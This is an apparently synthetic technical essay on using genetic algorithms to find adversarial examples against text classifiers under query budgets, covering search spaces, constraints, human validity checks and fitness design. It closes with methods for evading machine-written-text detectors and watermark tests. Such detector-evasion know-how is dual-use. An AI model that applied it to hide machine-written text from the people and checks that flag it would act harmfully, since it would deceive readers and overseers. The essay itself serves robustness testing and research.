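# Genetic algorithms for black-box evasion of text classifiers and detectors under a fixed query budget

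## The problem: changing a classifier's answer by querying it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. It might label a film review positive or negative, a news story sport or business, or an essay human-written or machine-written. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. They can be very accurate on ordinary text and still go wrong when a single word changes. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library for robustness tests, gives an example from a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model. The classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence when "spotless" replaced "perfect".

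The second sentence is an adversarial example, which is an edited text that the target model (the classifier under test) gets wrong although its meaning and correct label are unchanged. Both conditions are needed because an edit can keep the meaning but change the correct label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label, so the classifier would be right to change its answer.

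People who build classifiers search for adversarial examples to learn how easily their models fail, and sometimes to retrain the models on those examples. A genetic algorithm can search for them by keeping a pool of edited versions of a text and creating new versions from the ones that come closest to changing the model's answer. The same search applies to detectors, which are classifiers that flag one kind of text, such as machine-written prose.

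### What a query gives back

A classifier computes a number for each label, usually rescales these numbers into probabilities that sum to 1, and answers with the label that has the highest number. Someone who has the model's weights can see all of this and can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. A tester with black-box access doesn't know the architecture, weights, or training data, and can only submit texts and see what the classifier returns. Each text submitted and answered is one query.

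The difficulty of changing a classifier's answer depends heavily on what the classifier returns for each query. With score access, it returns a number, such as a class probability, along with its label. With label-only access, it returns only the label. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and changing one word lowers that to 0.70. A tester with score access knows that the edit helped and can build on it, but a tester with label-only access sees "positive" both times and cannot tell this edit from a useless one.

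The literature mostly calls access to a classifier's scores soft-label and access to only its labels hard-label, though *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) notes that the soft-label case is sometimes called "greybox". In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) regard the hard-label case as more practical to study, arguing that most real services return no confidence scores.

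The clearest figures on how much the score helps an attacker come from images. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked one image classifier under three levels of access. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries when the classifier returned every class probability, 49,624 when it returned only the top label with its probability, and about 2.7 million when it returned only the top label. Their attacks aimed at a specific wrong label, which is harder than causing any error, so the counts themselves do not carry over to text.

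### Why queries are limited

An outsider usually pays for each query to someone else's classifier. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, estimate that one adversarial example costs roughly $0.50 to $1 on a commercial cloud service, assuming 1,000 queries of 500 characters each. At that rate, a test set of a thousand texts costs $500 or more. Services also cap how fast a customer may send requests, and a slow model further limits the query rate. The queries may also be noticed. Li and Yang compare the traffic to a denial-of-service attack, and Guo and colleagues point out that a mass of nearly identical inputs can give the sender away.

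Researchers express these limits as a query budget. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines it as the maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack counts as a failure. The budget should include every query the search makes on that text, including setup queries and failed attempts. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) apply it this way in *OASIS*, where they run several attacks in sequence on the same text and give each one only the queries left over from the previous attacks.

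People who test their own classifier on their own hardware have none of the outsider's reasons to limit queries, but they set a budget anyway. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared defences for text classifiers in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. They argue that almost no model stays accurate under unlimited queries, so a test without a cap is unfair to the defender and does little to separate good defences from bad ones. They also had to limit the benchmark's running time. Their cap is the number of synonyms allowed per word times the number of words in the text. At 50 synonyms, a 44-word news item gets 2,200 queries and a 208-word film review gets 10,400. The rule follows from greedy search, which replaces each word at most once and so tries each synonym at most once.

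Search time also matters in adversarial training, where developers need to generate thousands of adversarial examples quickly to add to the training data. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) note in *Searching for a Search Method* that a faster search may be better for this purpose, even if it succeeds less often.

### The four parts of an attack

Published attacks on text share a common structure, though they look very different from one another. Most of the field now describes them with a scheme from Morris and colleagues, whose library assembles every attack from four components.

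- The goal states what counts as success. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen label. With only two labels, the two goals are the same.
- The allowed edits (the library's word is "transformation") determine which changes the search may try, such as swapping a word for a thesaurus synonym or a letter for a lookalike.
- The constraints are rules that the edited text must satisfy, for instance a minimum similarity to the original or a ban on replacing a noun with a verb.
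- The search method decides which of the permitted edits to try, and in what order. This is where a genetic algorithm belongs, next to greedy search and beam search.

Roth, Gao and colleagues used the same scheme in their 2021 survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, because many attacks with different names differ in only one component. They found that replacing one word or character with another is by far the most common edit, ahead of inserting, deleting and reordering.

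The allowed edits and the constraints together fix the search space: all edited versions of a text that the rules permit. Its size explains why anyone needs a clever search at all. Take a text of W words, each with T possible substitutes. Each word can stay as it is or become one of its T substitutes, which makes T + 1 options per word. The choices are independent, so there are (T+1)^W combinations, and one of them is the original text. The number of edited versions is therefore

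(T+1)^W − 1.

A 20-word sentence with 5 substitutes per word has 6^20 − 1 edited versions, or about 3.7 × 10^15. At a thousand queries a second, trying them all would take over 100,000 years.

If the rules allow changes to at most 4 of the 20 words, the number of possible versions falls to about 3.2 million. That is still far more than a budget of a few thousand queries can cover, and the number grows steeply with the length of the text.

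In the formula, more substitutes or looser constraints mean more versions, and a larger set of versions is likely to contain more that fool the model, whatever the search method. Yoo and colleagues complain that many papers introduced a new search method and a new search space together, so readers cannot tell which of the two raised the success rate.

### How a genetic algorithm searches

Genetic algorithms borrow their vocabulary from natural selection. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate solutions, the population, and improves it over a series of rounds, the generations. For text, each member of the population is one edited version of the original. The program need not store the whole text each time. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, store only a list of positions and replacement words. Their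 illustration turns "green grapes are very tasty" into "green apples are highly tasty" with two entries, one for word 2 and one for word 4. (The first of these swaps also shows why constraints matter, since apples are not grapes.)

The search begins with a population of lightly edited versions, often with random choices of which word to change. Each generation then goes through the same steps:

1. The program queries the target model with each version and computes its fitness, the number by which it ranks the population. With score access a natural choice is how far the probability of the correct label has fallen.
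2. Selection picks parents, usually favouring higher fitness but leaving weaker versions some chance.
3. Crossover makes a new version by combining the edits of two parents.
4. Mutation changes the new version a little, usually by replacing one more word.

The new versions form the next generation. The run stops when the target model mislabels a version, the number of generations reaches a set limit, or the query budget runs out.

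Most other searches lack a crossover step. Suppose that in one version of a review, replacing word 3 lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.80, and in another, replacing word 11 lowers it to 0.85. A child that inherits both edits may do better than either parent, and the search finds this combination without testing every pair of words. The child may also do no better, because words in a sentence interact and two helpful edits can cancel out. In that case, the search can continue from other combinations in the population.

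The usual argument for using genetic algorithms on text is that they don't need gradients. An attack on an image classifier can change every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, and the picture looks the same. Words can't be changed slightly in this way, and Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) observe in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that one cannot compute a gradient with respect to discrete words at all. Testers who hold the model's weights can still use gradients, because networks convert words into lists of numbers. Roth and colleagues describe attacks that take the gradient with respect to those numbers and use it to estimate which swap would do the most damage. Testers with only black-box access can't do this, but they can use a genetic algorithm if the classifier returns a score, because the algorithm only needs a way to rank finished candidates.

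This argument is sound, but it doesn't favour genetic algorithms over greedy search or beam search, which need no gradient either. A genetic algorithm's advantage over them could come from its population. As Guo and colleagues explain, greedy search picks a position, locks in the change and moves on, so it can miss combinations that would have worked. They also criticise the genetic algorithm that an earlier group used with label-only access, which they say easily gets stuck in local optima and uses many queries to maintain its population. The case for genetic algorithms therefore depends on whether a broader search improves results enough to justify the extra queries, and only experiments with equal budgets and equal search spaces can settle that.

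Alzantot and colleagues brought the method to text in 2018. Black-box attacks with confidence scores were already familiar for images, but the researchers wrote that nobody had yet explored them for natural language. Their genetic algorithm replaced words with near-synonyms and fooled a sentiment classifier on 97% of the reviews they tried. In June 2026, Singh and colleagues published a new variant that uses the context around a word to propose replacements. Two months later, Chen and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to evolve the order in which to run three attacks out of a pool of seven, while the attacks themselves edit the texts.

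### Measures and test sets

Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the search finds an adversarial example. Texts that the model already gets wrong do not count, since there is nothing to attack. After-attack accuracy is the target model's accuracy once every test text has been attacked. The two are tied together by the model's original accuracy:

after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

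Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) report that TextFooler, the greedy attack they introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, reduced the accuracy of a BERT classifier of film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. The success rate, measured as a share of the reviews the classifier originally got right, is therefore 74.5 / 86.0, or about 87%. Dividing by all the reviews would give 74.5%, so success rates from two papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

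Perturbation rate is the percentage of words changed, so changing three words in a 20-word sentence gives a rate of 15%. Chen and colleagues average it over successful attacks only, which is reasonable, but an attack that succeeds only on easy texts can then have a misleadingly low rate. The average number of queries per text measures efficiency. Leaving out failures makes an attack look more efficient than it is, because a failed search often uses its whole query budget.

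Papers on this topic often use the same four public test sets. The lengths below are the averages Jin and colleagues report, and the last column shows the result of the search-space formula with 5 substitutes per word.

| Test set | Texts and labels | Average length | Edited versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 20 words | 3.7 × 10^15 |
| AG News | News titles with descriptions, four topics | 43 words | 2.9 × 10^33 |
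| Yelp | Customer reviews, positive or negative | 152 words | 1.9 × 10^118 |
| IMDB | Full film reviews, positive or negative | 215 words | 2.0 × 10^167 |

Reported text lengths vary a little from paper to paper, but these differences are harmless. Chen and colleagues count 18 words for MR and 133 for Yelp, and Li and colleagues count 208 for IMDB. Truncation matters more. Alzantot and colleagues report an average of 229 words for IMDB reviews but limited the texts to 100 words in their experiments, so their 97% applies to reviews less than half the usual length.

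## Choosing the allowed edits and checking that the meaning survives

The 97% success rate of Alzantot and colleagues depends on the edits they allowed and the constraints they set before the first query. A search that may replace "good" with "bad" will change a sentiment classifier's prediction nearly every time, but few of its results will be adversarial examples because the edits also change the text's meaning. Much of the disagreement about how fragile text classifiers are comes from differences in these choices.

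### Where the substitute words come from

Most genetic attacks on text replace whole words, so they need a list of candidate substitutes for each word. Alzantot and colleagues took theirs from word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed so that words with similar surroundings get similar numbers. Antonyms such as "good" and "bad" appear in much the same sentences, so their vectors are similar too. Counter-fitting corrects this by moving the vectors of synonyms closer together and those of antonyms further apart. Alzantot and colleagues' attack then uses a word's eight nearest neighbours as its substitutes, and TextFooler uses 50.

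Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked what such lists contain. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in a set of AG News stories, they compared the 30 nearest neighbours with WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. On average, the 30 neighbours included no antonyms, so counter-fitting does exclude those. But they included only 1.2 synonyms, of which 0.2 matched the word's sense in the sentence. Another 1.6 were other forms of the same word, and the remaining 27 were neither synonyms, antonyms nor other forms. WordNet omits some synonyms that a reader would accept, but that can hardly account for 27 candidates in 30.

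Taking the substitutes from WordNet itself causes a different problem, because WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word and the attacks merge the lists. In a film review that says "I highly recommend it", "commend" is an acceptable substitute, but "urge", which WordNet lists for the sense in which a travel agent recommends staying at home, is not. Chiang and Lee sorted 26,600 replacements made by PWWS, a greedy attack that uses WordNet, and found that 20.2% matched the right sense and 75.4% belonged to a wrong one. These figures are approximate because a program assigned the senses.

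HowNet, a database of Chinese and English words, describes each word by its sememes, which are minimal units of meaning. Words with the same sememes count as substitutes. The descriptions are coarse, so words for different things can share the same description.

The fourth source is a masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to fill gaps in text. The program hides a word and takes the model's most probable guesses. These fit the sentence well but can change its meaning, since "great" and "awful" both fit the gap in "the food was ___". In Chiang and Lee's test, a list of 30 guesses from BERT contained fewer than half a synonym on average, and there were about six antonyms per hundred lists. An attack tries the candidates on the target model and keeps the one that does the most damage, so even a single antonym has a good chance of ending up in the text.

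GAversary, Singh and colleagues' genetic algorithm, combines two of these sources. It hides the word to be replaced, then uses the vectors of up to four words on each side to find words that fit the gap. Its substitutes therefore tend to fit the context but do not always keep the meaning.

Character edits, such as a swapped letter, avoid the synonym problem because readers can usually work out the intended word, but they are easy to notice and a spelling checker can undo many of them. Rewriting whole sentences allows more natural changes but gives the rewriting model more room to alter the content. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) gives a small-scale example with financial statements. A paraphrasing model kept the correct label in every text that people checked. After it was trained to fool a classifier, it did so about eight times as often,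 but the share of texts that kept their label fell to 59%.

### Constraints

Constraints discard bad candidates before they reach the target model. Word-substitution attacks mostly use five:

- **Embedding distance** sets a minimum similarity between the vectors of the old word and the new one. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Morris and colleagues give the minimum as 0.5 for TextFooler and 0.75 for the 2018 genetic attack.
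- **Part of speech** (noun, verb and so on) must stay the same.
- **Sentence similarity** compares the whole text, or a window around the changed word, before and after the edit. An encoder, usually the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each version into one vector, and the program compares the two.
- **Language-model fit** ranks the candidates by how probable a language model finds them in that position.
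- **A cap on words changed** limits the total damage. Alzantot and colleagues set it at 20% for film reviews.

None of these checks involves the target model. The tester runs the word vectors, the tagger, the encoder and the language model on their own machine, and submits only the texts that pass. The checks can also save queries. In the 2018 genetic attack, each mutation starts from eight neighbours, the language model keeps at most four, and only those go to the target model. The checks do take computation, because the encoder has to process every candidate text and may be as large as the target model. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least computation.

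Tighter constraints can still raise the number of queries indirectly. When Morris and colleagues tightened them on film-review sentences, the genetic algorithm's average rose from 3,226 to 4,432 queries, most likely because more of its runs failed and continued to the last generation. The average for greedy search fell from 77 to 27 because fewer candidates remained.

A genetic algorithm also has to repeat the checks after crossover. Two parents that each change 15% of the words, at different positions, can produce a child that changes up to 30% and breaks a 20% cap. Yoo and colleagues found that the original genetic attack skipped this check. Their version retries a failed crossover up to 20 times and, if every retry fails, copies one of the parents.

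A sentence-similarity constraint can have little effect if it compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, because every step can pass the test while the text drifts a long way. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found this problem in TextFooler. The attack succeeded on 88.8% of AG News texts with no similarity constraint and on 85.0% with the constraint as written. Comparing with the original, at the same threshold, cut the rate to 25.0%.

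Averaging similarity scores over sentences also hides changes in meaning. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), a shared-task team attacked classifiers that judge the credibility of short texts. The automatic similarity measure averaged the scores of each text's sentences. If one sentence in six scores 0.4 and the others score 1, the average is 0.9, which looks like a faithful edit. People who read the texts as a whole judged that only 11% had kept their meaning. About half the examples the team examined introduced false information, such as an athlete who became a maid, and about a quarter negated the original.

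Chiang and Lee found that LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker that some attacks use as a constraint, misses most wrong verb forms.

### How much the search space decides

Yoo and colleagues measured the effect of the search space by running the same search methods in three different spaces against a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews.

| Substitutes from | Greedy search: success | Greedy search: average queries | Genetic algorithm: success |
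|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted word vectors | 39.5% | 810 | 37.6% |
| WordNet | 63.2% | 1,480 | 62.1% |
| HowNet | 93.2% | 3,668 | 89.3% |

Changing the source of substitutes moved the greedy search's success rate by 54 points, while the best and worst of ten search methods differed by 17 points within the word-vector space. Greedy search tries every permitted substitute at each step, and with HowNet it needed more than four times as many queries although it changed fewer words. HowNet's lists of substitutes must therefore have been much longer, which may explain why it did so well.

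The three spaces differed in their constraints as well as their word lists. Yoo and colleagues required a word-vector similarity of at least 0.9 only for the first space, because many HowNet and WordNet substitutes might have no vector. They assumed that words from a curated database would be close enough in meaning, but Chiang and Lee's count for WordNet shows that this assumption is weak.

Two other experiments changed only the attack's constraints. Morris and colleagues took TextFooler, raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and added a grammar check with LanguageTool. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. They then removed one constraint at a time. The Yelp rate rose to 74.6% without the word-similarity limit, 22.9% without the sentence-similarity limit, and 5.8% without the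 grammar check.

Hauser and colleagues instead added a mild word-similarity limit of 0.5 to attacks that had none. On AG News, the success rate of PWWS dropped from 65% to 16%. BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from BERT, dropped from 79% to 21%, and BAE, a similar attack with a strict sentence-similarity limit, dropped from 14% to below 1%. In both experiments, the check on individual words caused most of the drop. A sentence-similarity check can miss a bad replacement because the many unchanged words keep the sentence's vector nearly the same.

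Hauser and colleagues object that the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 also reject replacements that people accept. A low success rate under very strict constraints therefore doesn't show that few valid adversarial examples exist.

### What human readers found

Papers usually count a success when the target model misclassifies the edited text and the text passes the automatic constraints. Only people can judge whether the text still deserves its original label. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 of their edited film reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. The volunteers also compared 100 pairs of original and edited texts on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which the researchers took as a small difference, though it is close to the midpoint of 2.5. They did not report how often the volunteers labelled unedited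 reviews correctly, so the 92.3% has no baseline. A matching label also doesn't show that the rest of the meaning survived, since a hostile review may stay hostile after its sentences stop making sense.

Morris and colleagues asked judges more directly whether the same genetic attack preserved the meaning of IMDB reviews, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the lowest acceptable average. The genetic attack scored 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28. LanguageTool found that 32% of the genetic attack's texts and 50% of TextFooler's had more errors than the originals. Some changes reversed a review's verdict. For example, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which the classifier labeled negative. Morris and colleagues argue that earlier studies got better scores because they asked whether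 two texts were "similar", and people will say that of any two long texts that differ by a few words.

The harshest estimate comes from Hauser and colleagues. They showed crowdworkers single replacements by four attacks, none of them genetic, and asked whether each preserved the meaning. Even for TextFooler, which did best, workers at least "somewhat agreed" for only 24% of replacements shown in context. To get from replacements to texts, the researchers counted a text as valid only if every replacement in it was valid:

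share of valid texts ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful texts with i replacements, and q is the share of valid replacements. With q = 0.24, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two has a 5.8% chance, and one with three has a 1.4% chance. Over all successful texts, this gave a valid share of about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, so the paper claims that 96% to 99% of successes are invalid.

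The formula treats replacements as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, since readers are less forgiving of several changes at once. But the assumption could also make the estimate too low. If a quarter of texts contain only good replacements and the rest contain only bad ones, a quarter of the texts are valid no matter how many words are changed. The figure for single replacements is more reliable because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

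Studies that asked raters only about the label reported milder results. For *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) attacked 170 IMDB reviews and had independent raters judge the sentiment. Among the texts that fooled the classifier after a faster version of the 2018 genetic attack, raters found the original sentiment in 86%. The figure was 93% for TextFooler, 82% for BAE, and 58% for people who tried to fool the classifier by hand.

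Raters found the original sentiment in 86% of the texts on which the genetic attack succeeded. The attack succeeded on only 38% of the reviews, so that figure is based on about 65 texts and could be off by eight points either way. Raters found the original sentiment in 98% of the failed texts, and this difference is more informative than the 86% alone. A search that stops when the classifier changes its answer is more likely to stop on texts whose sentiment really has changed.

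The largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words, some original and the rest edited by nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of the edited texts and 88.8% of the originals. The paper reports that people would put 28% of the edited texts in a different class, but participants also mislabelled 11.2% of the originals, so the edits account for only about 17 points of that figure. Participants suspected a computer had altered 60% of the edited texts and 21% of the originals.

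For single attacks, the share of texts that keep their label follows the source of substitute words quite closely. TextFooler, which uses counter-fitted vectors, kept the label in 85.9% of texts, and two genetic algorithms that also use word vectors kept it in 84.2% and 87.5%. None of these rates differed significantly from the rate for the original texts. PWWS, which uses WordNet, reached 74.8%. A particle swarm attack, another population-based search, used HowNet and reached 63.5%. BAE reached 55.4%, little better than chance. Among the three sources that Yoo and colleagues compared, attack success rates run in the opposite order. The texts came from different experiments with different constraints, but a tester who moves from word vectors to HowNet should expect part of the gain in success rate to come from texts that people would also relabel.

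### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) used GPT-4 to decide which label an edited text deserved. In a manual check of 100 edited texts, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on more than 80% of those that a person could label. The researchers counted incomprehensible texts separately, and TextFooler produced far more of them than DeepWordBug, an attack that edits characters.

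*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write the substitutes, then had two people and GPT-4 rate validity and naturalness. Their ratings largely agreed. Both checks used a 2023 model and small samples, and current models are much stronger. A tester who relies on a model judge still needs a sample labelled by people to measure the judge's errors, and should include "makes no sense" as a possible answer.

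### What to inspect by hand

Singh and colleagues print examples of GAversary's edits, which are useful because the algorithm runs without a part-of-speech or similarity constraint. It changed about 21% of the words in film-review sentences. An average similarity score would not reveal most of the errors below.

| Original | GAversary's version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Congress" passes a bill | "Senate" | A fact; the news topic stays the same |
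| "Melbourne" | Another Australian city | A place |
| "figures" from a real-life story | "numerals" | The sense of the word |
| "to portray themselves" | "to describes themselves" | The verb form |
| success of "Games" | success of "Gaming" | Possibly the topic, and with it the label |
| "the screen" | "per screen" | A function word |
| the "final" frontier | the "ultimate" frontier | Nothing important |

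Reading the output can also reveal that a constraint isn't working. GAversary is supposed to leave common function words alone, yet Singh and colleagues saw it replace "the" with "per" several times.

Word swaps fail on names, dates and initials because texts use words such as Melbourne and Sydney in the same way, so their vectors lie close together. Counter-fitting separates antonyms but not cities. A2T, a rival attack in the same paper, turned Wednesday into Thursday. Singh and colleagues suggest using software that recognises names, so that the program could exclude them from editing.

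Whether an edit that changes a fact also changes the correct label depends on the classifier's task. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) sorts errors into syntactic, semantic and factual ones, and a topic classifier can reasonably be expected to withstand factual errors. For example, replacing "Congress" with "the Senate" doesn't change a story's topic. If the classifier checks claims, however, the same swap can make a true statement false, so the original label no longer applies.

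The wording of the question also affects readers' answers. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many crowdworkers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the sentence. The researchers had to add a note with an example. Readers should label the edited text before they see the original, with unedited texts mixed in to measure their ordinary error rate. They should then compare the two versions with the changes marked. A hundred texts are enough to catch gross failures. If 86 of them keep their label, the 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points.

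## Building the fitness function from the classifier's scores

Once testers have chosen the allowed edits and the constraints, the genetic algorithm needs a number by which to rank the versions that pass. With score access, it can compute this fitness from the probabilities that the target model returns. (Label-only access needs a different approach, which a later section covers.) Write p(y) for the probability of label y. Three formulas are common:

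- **The probability of the wanted label**, p(wanted), suits a targeted attack. Alzantot and colleagues used it in 2018.
- **One minus the probability of the true label**, 1 − p(true), suits an untargeted attack. It is the default in TextAttack, the library by Morris and colleagues.
- **The margin**, p(best other label) − p(true), is negative while the model is right and passes zero when it goes wrong.

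With two labels, all three formulas rank candidates identically, because each rises whenever p(true) falls. With more labels they can disagree. Suppose a classifier sorts news into four topics, a story belongs to World, and a targeted attack wants Business. Three edited versions get these probabilities:

| Version | World (true) | Sports | Business | Science | 1 − p(true) | Margin | p(Business) |
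|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.52 | **−0.02** | 0.04 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.60** | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.17 | **0.38** |

Each formula ranks a different version first. If the goal is any misclassification, version A is the closest, since moving just over 0.01 of probability from World to Sports is enough. Version B has the lowest probability for World but needs a shift of 0.10. The true label can still rank first with a probability of 0.30 if the other labels split the rest evenly enough, and it can fail to rank first with 0.49, so 1 − p(true) doesn't measure how close a text is to being misclassified. TextAttack therefore checks for success separately, by testing whether the top label has changed.

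Singh and colleagues describe GAversary's fitness as the gap between the two class scores, but add that it follows TextAttack's default, which is 1 − p(true). The two definitions rank candidates identically for film reviews, which have two labels, but can rank them differently on AG News, which has four.

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which attacks image classifiers, used a fourth formula, log p − log(sum of the other probabilities), where p is the probability of the wanted label. The second term was partly meant to reward a fall in the other labels too. But the other probabilities always add up to 1 − p, so the formula equals log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the wanted label, and ranks candidates exactly as p does. It does space them differently, which affects which versions become parents. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.010 adds only 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to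 the log-odds.

### From fitness to a chance of selection

The simplest selection rule divides each version's fitness by the population's total:

P(i) = F(i) / Σ F(j)

Alzantot and colleagues describe this rule for text, and OpenAttack, another open-source library, implements it. The alternative is a softmax with a temperature T:

P(i) = exp(F(i)/T) / Σ exp(F(j)/T)

TextAttack uses the softmax with T = 0.3 even in its reimplementation of the 2018 algorithm, so two programs described as implementing that algorithm can choose parents differently.

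Take a population of four versions, with 1 − p(true) as the fitness:

| Version | Fitness | Division by total | Softmax, T = 0.3 | Softmax, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 6% | 13% | 2% |
| B | 0.10 | 13% | 15% | 3% |
| C | 0.20 | 25% | 22% | 7% |
| D | 0.45 | 56% | 50% | 88% |

For D at T = 0.3, exp(0.45/0.3) is 4.48 and the four exponentials add up to 9.01, so D's selection probability is 50%. A lower temperature concentrates the choice on the best version, and a higher one spreads it out. Both parents are D in 25% of draws at T = 0.3 and in 78% at T = 0.1. Crossing D with itself only produces D, so in those draws anything new has to come from mutation.

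Dividing each fitness by the total gives selection probabilities that depend on the ratios between fitness values, while the softmax depends on their differences. This matters most at the start of a run, when a confident classifier gives every version a tiny fitness. If four versions have fitness values of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.010, division gives the best one a 59% chance of selection. The softmax at T = 0.3 gives it 25.5% and the worst 24.7%, which is close to picking uniformly at random.

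Log-odds restore the contrast, but they need a different temperature. For the same four versions, a softmax over log-odds gives the best one a 95% chance at T = 0.3 and 59% at T = 1. The 59% matches the result of dividing each probability by the total, because exp(log-odds) is p / (1 − p), which is almost equal to p when p is small. A temperature tuned for probabilities is not a safe default for log-odds or raw model scores.

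Division also fails with negative numbers, and both the margin and the log-odds are usually negative until the attack is close to success. GenAttack has a related problem in crossover, where the published formula gives the first parent's share of the features as F(1) / (F(1) + F(2)). If the log-odds are −1 and −3, the better parent contributes a quarter of the features and the worse one three quarters.

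### Saturation and rounding

A classifier with two labels computes its probability from a logit z, here the raw score of the true label minus that of the other:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The curve is steep near z = 0 and almost flat at large values, a flattening called saturation. An edit that lowers the logit from 8 to 7 covers an eighth of the distance to an error, but it lowers the probability by only 0.0006, from 0.9997 to 0.9991.

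When two versions of a text both score near 1, unrounded scores still rank them correctly, but an interface that rounds to two decimals returns 1.00 for both until the probability drops below 0.995, which is a logit of ln(0.995/0.005), or about 5.3. If each good edit lowers the logit by 0.5, a search that starts at a logit of 8 needs six good edits before the score changes to 0.99. Until then, the scores help no more than a bare label would. Each extra decimal raises the logit at which the score starts to change by about 2.3, to 7.6 with three decimals and 9.9 with four.

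The two libraries handle flat scores differently. OpenAttack keeps a substitute word only if it strictly improves the score. When the scores are flat, no substitute does, so its first population consists of 20 copies of the original, each with a fitness of zero. The program can't divide by a total fitness of zero, so it ends the attack. With eight substitutes per word, this takes about 200 queries. The tester sees a failed attack and can easily mistake it for evidence that the classifier is robust.

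When every score is zero, TextAttack's softmax gives every version the same chance of selection. The mutation step uses more queries, however, because whenever a word brings no gain, it tries another until none are left. With 20 words and eight substitutes each, it can submit 160 texts to mutate one member of the population and still leave that member unchanged.

Testers who own the classifier can avoid the problem by reading the logits. They should check how their software handles them, since TextAttack applies a softmax to classification outputs before scoring. This brings back the flat part of the probability curve, though without rounding to two decimals. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability also rounds to exactly 1 above a logit of about 17.

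Outsiders can sometimes recover the signal from the other label's probability. At logits of 8 and 7, that probability is 0.00034 and 0.00091, and an interface that returns significant digits will show the difference. If the interface returns 0.00 for both, taking logarithms can't restore the lost digits. Some operators round scores as a defence.

### What a detector returns

Detectors of machine-written text differ in what their scores measure and in where they set the threshold for flagging a text. Many are ordinary classifiers that return the probability that a machine wrote the text. Their threshold need not be 0.5, because an operator who wants few false accusations can choose one that flags only, say, 1% of human-written texts. If that threshold is 0.98, the matching logit is 3.9, and a text that starts at a logit of 8 has to lose about 4.1 to pass, instead of the 8 it would have to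 lose at a threshold of 0.5. But if the detector rounds its scores to two decimals, the score stays at 1.00 until the logit falls to about 5.3, so the search gets only the scores 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98 before the text passes.

Subtracting a fixed threshold from every score changes neither the ranking nor the softmax probabilities. The threshold affects when the search should stop. TextAttack lets users set a maximum score below which the attack counts as a success.

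Other detectors use a likelihood statistic, which measures how probable a text's words are under a language model, often as an average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). Machine-written text tends to use more predictable words. Some detectors compare the text's likelihood with that of slightly altered copies. The threshold again comes from a sample of human writing, and a suitable value can vary with genre and length. These statistics don't flatten out near an upper limit as a probability does, so most edits change the score measurably. In a 200-token text, replacing one token whose log-probability is −2 with one at −8 lowers the average by 0.03, before counting the effect on the tokens that follow. If the detector creates its altered copies at random, though, the same text can score differently on two queries, and a small gain may be noise.

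A watermark test works only on text from a generator that took part. In a common design, the generator uses a secret key to mark a fraction γ of the vocabulary as "green" at each step, and favours green tokens. The detector has the key and counts the green tokens, G, among the N tokens of the text:

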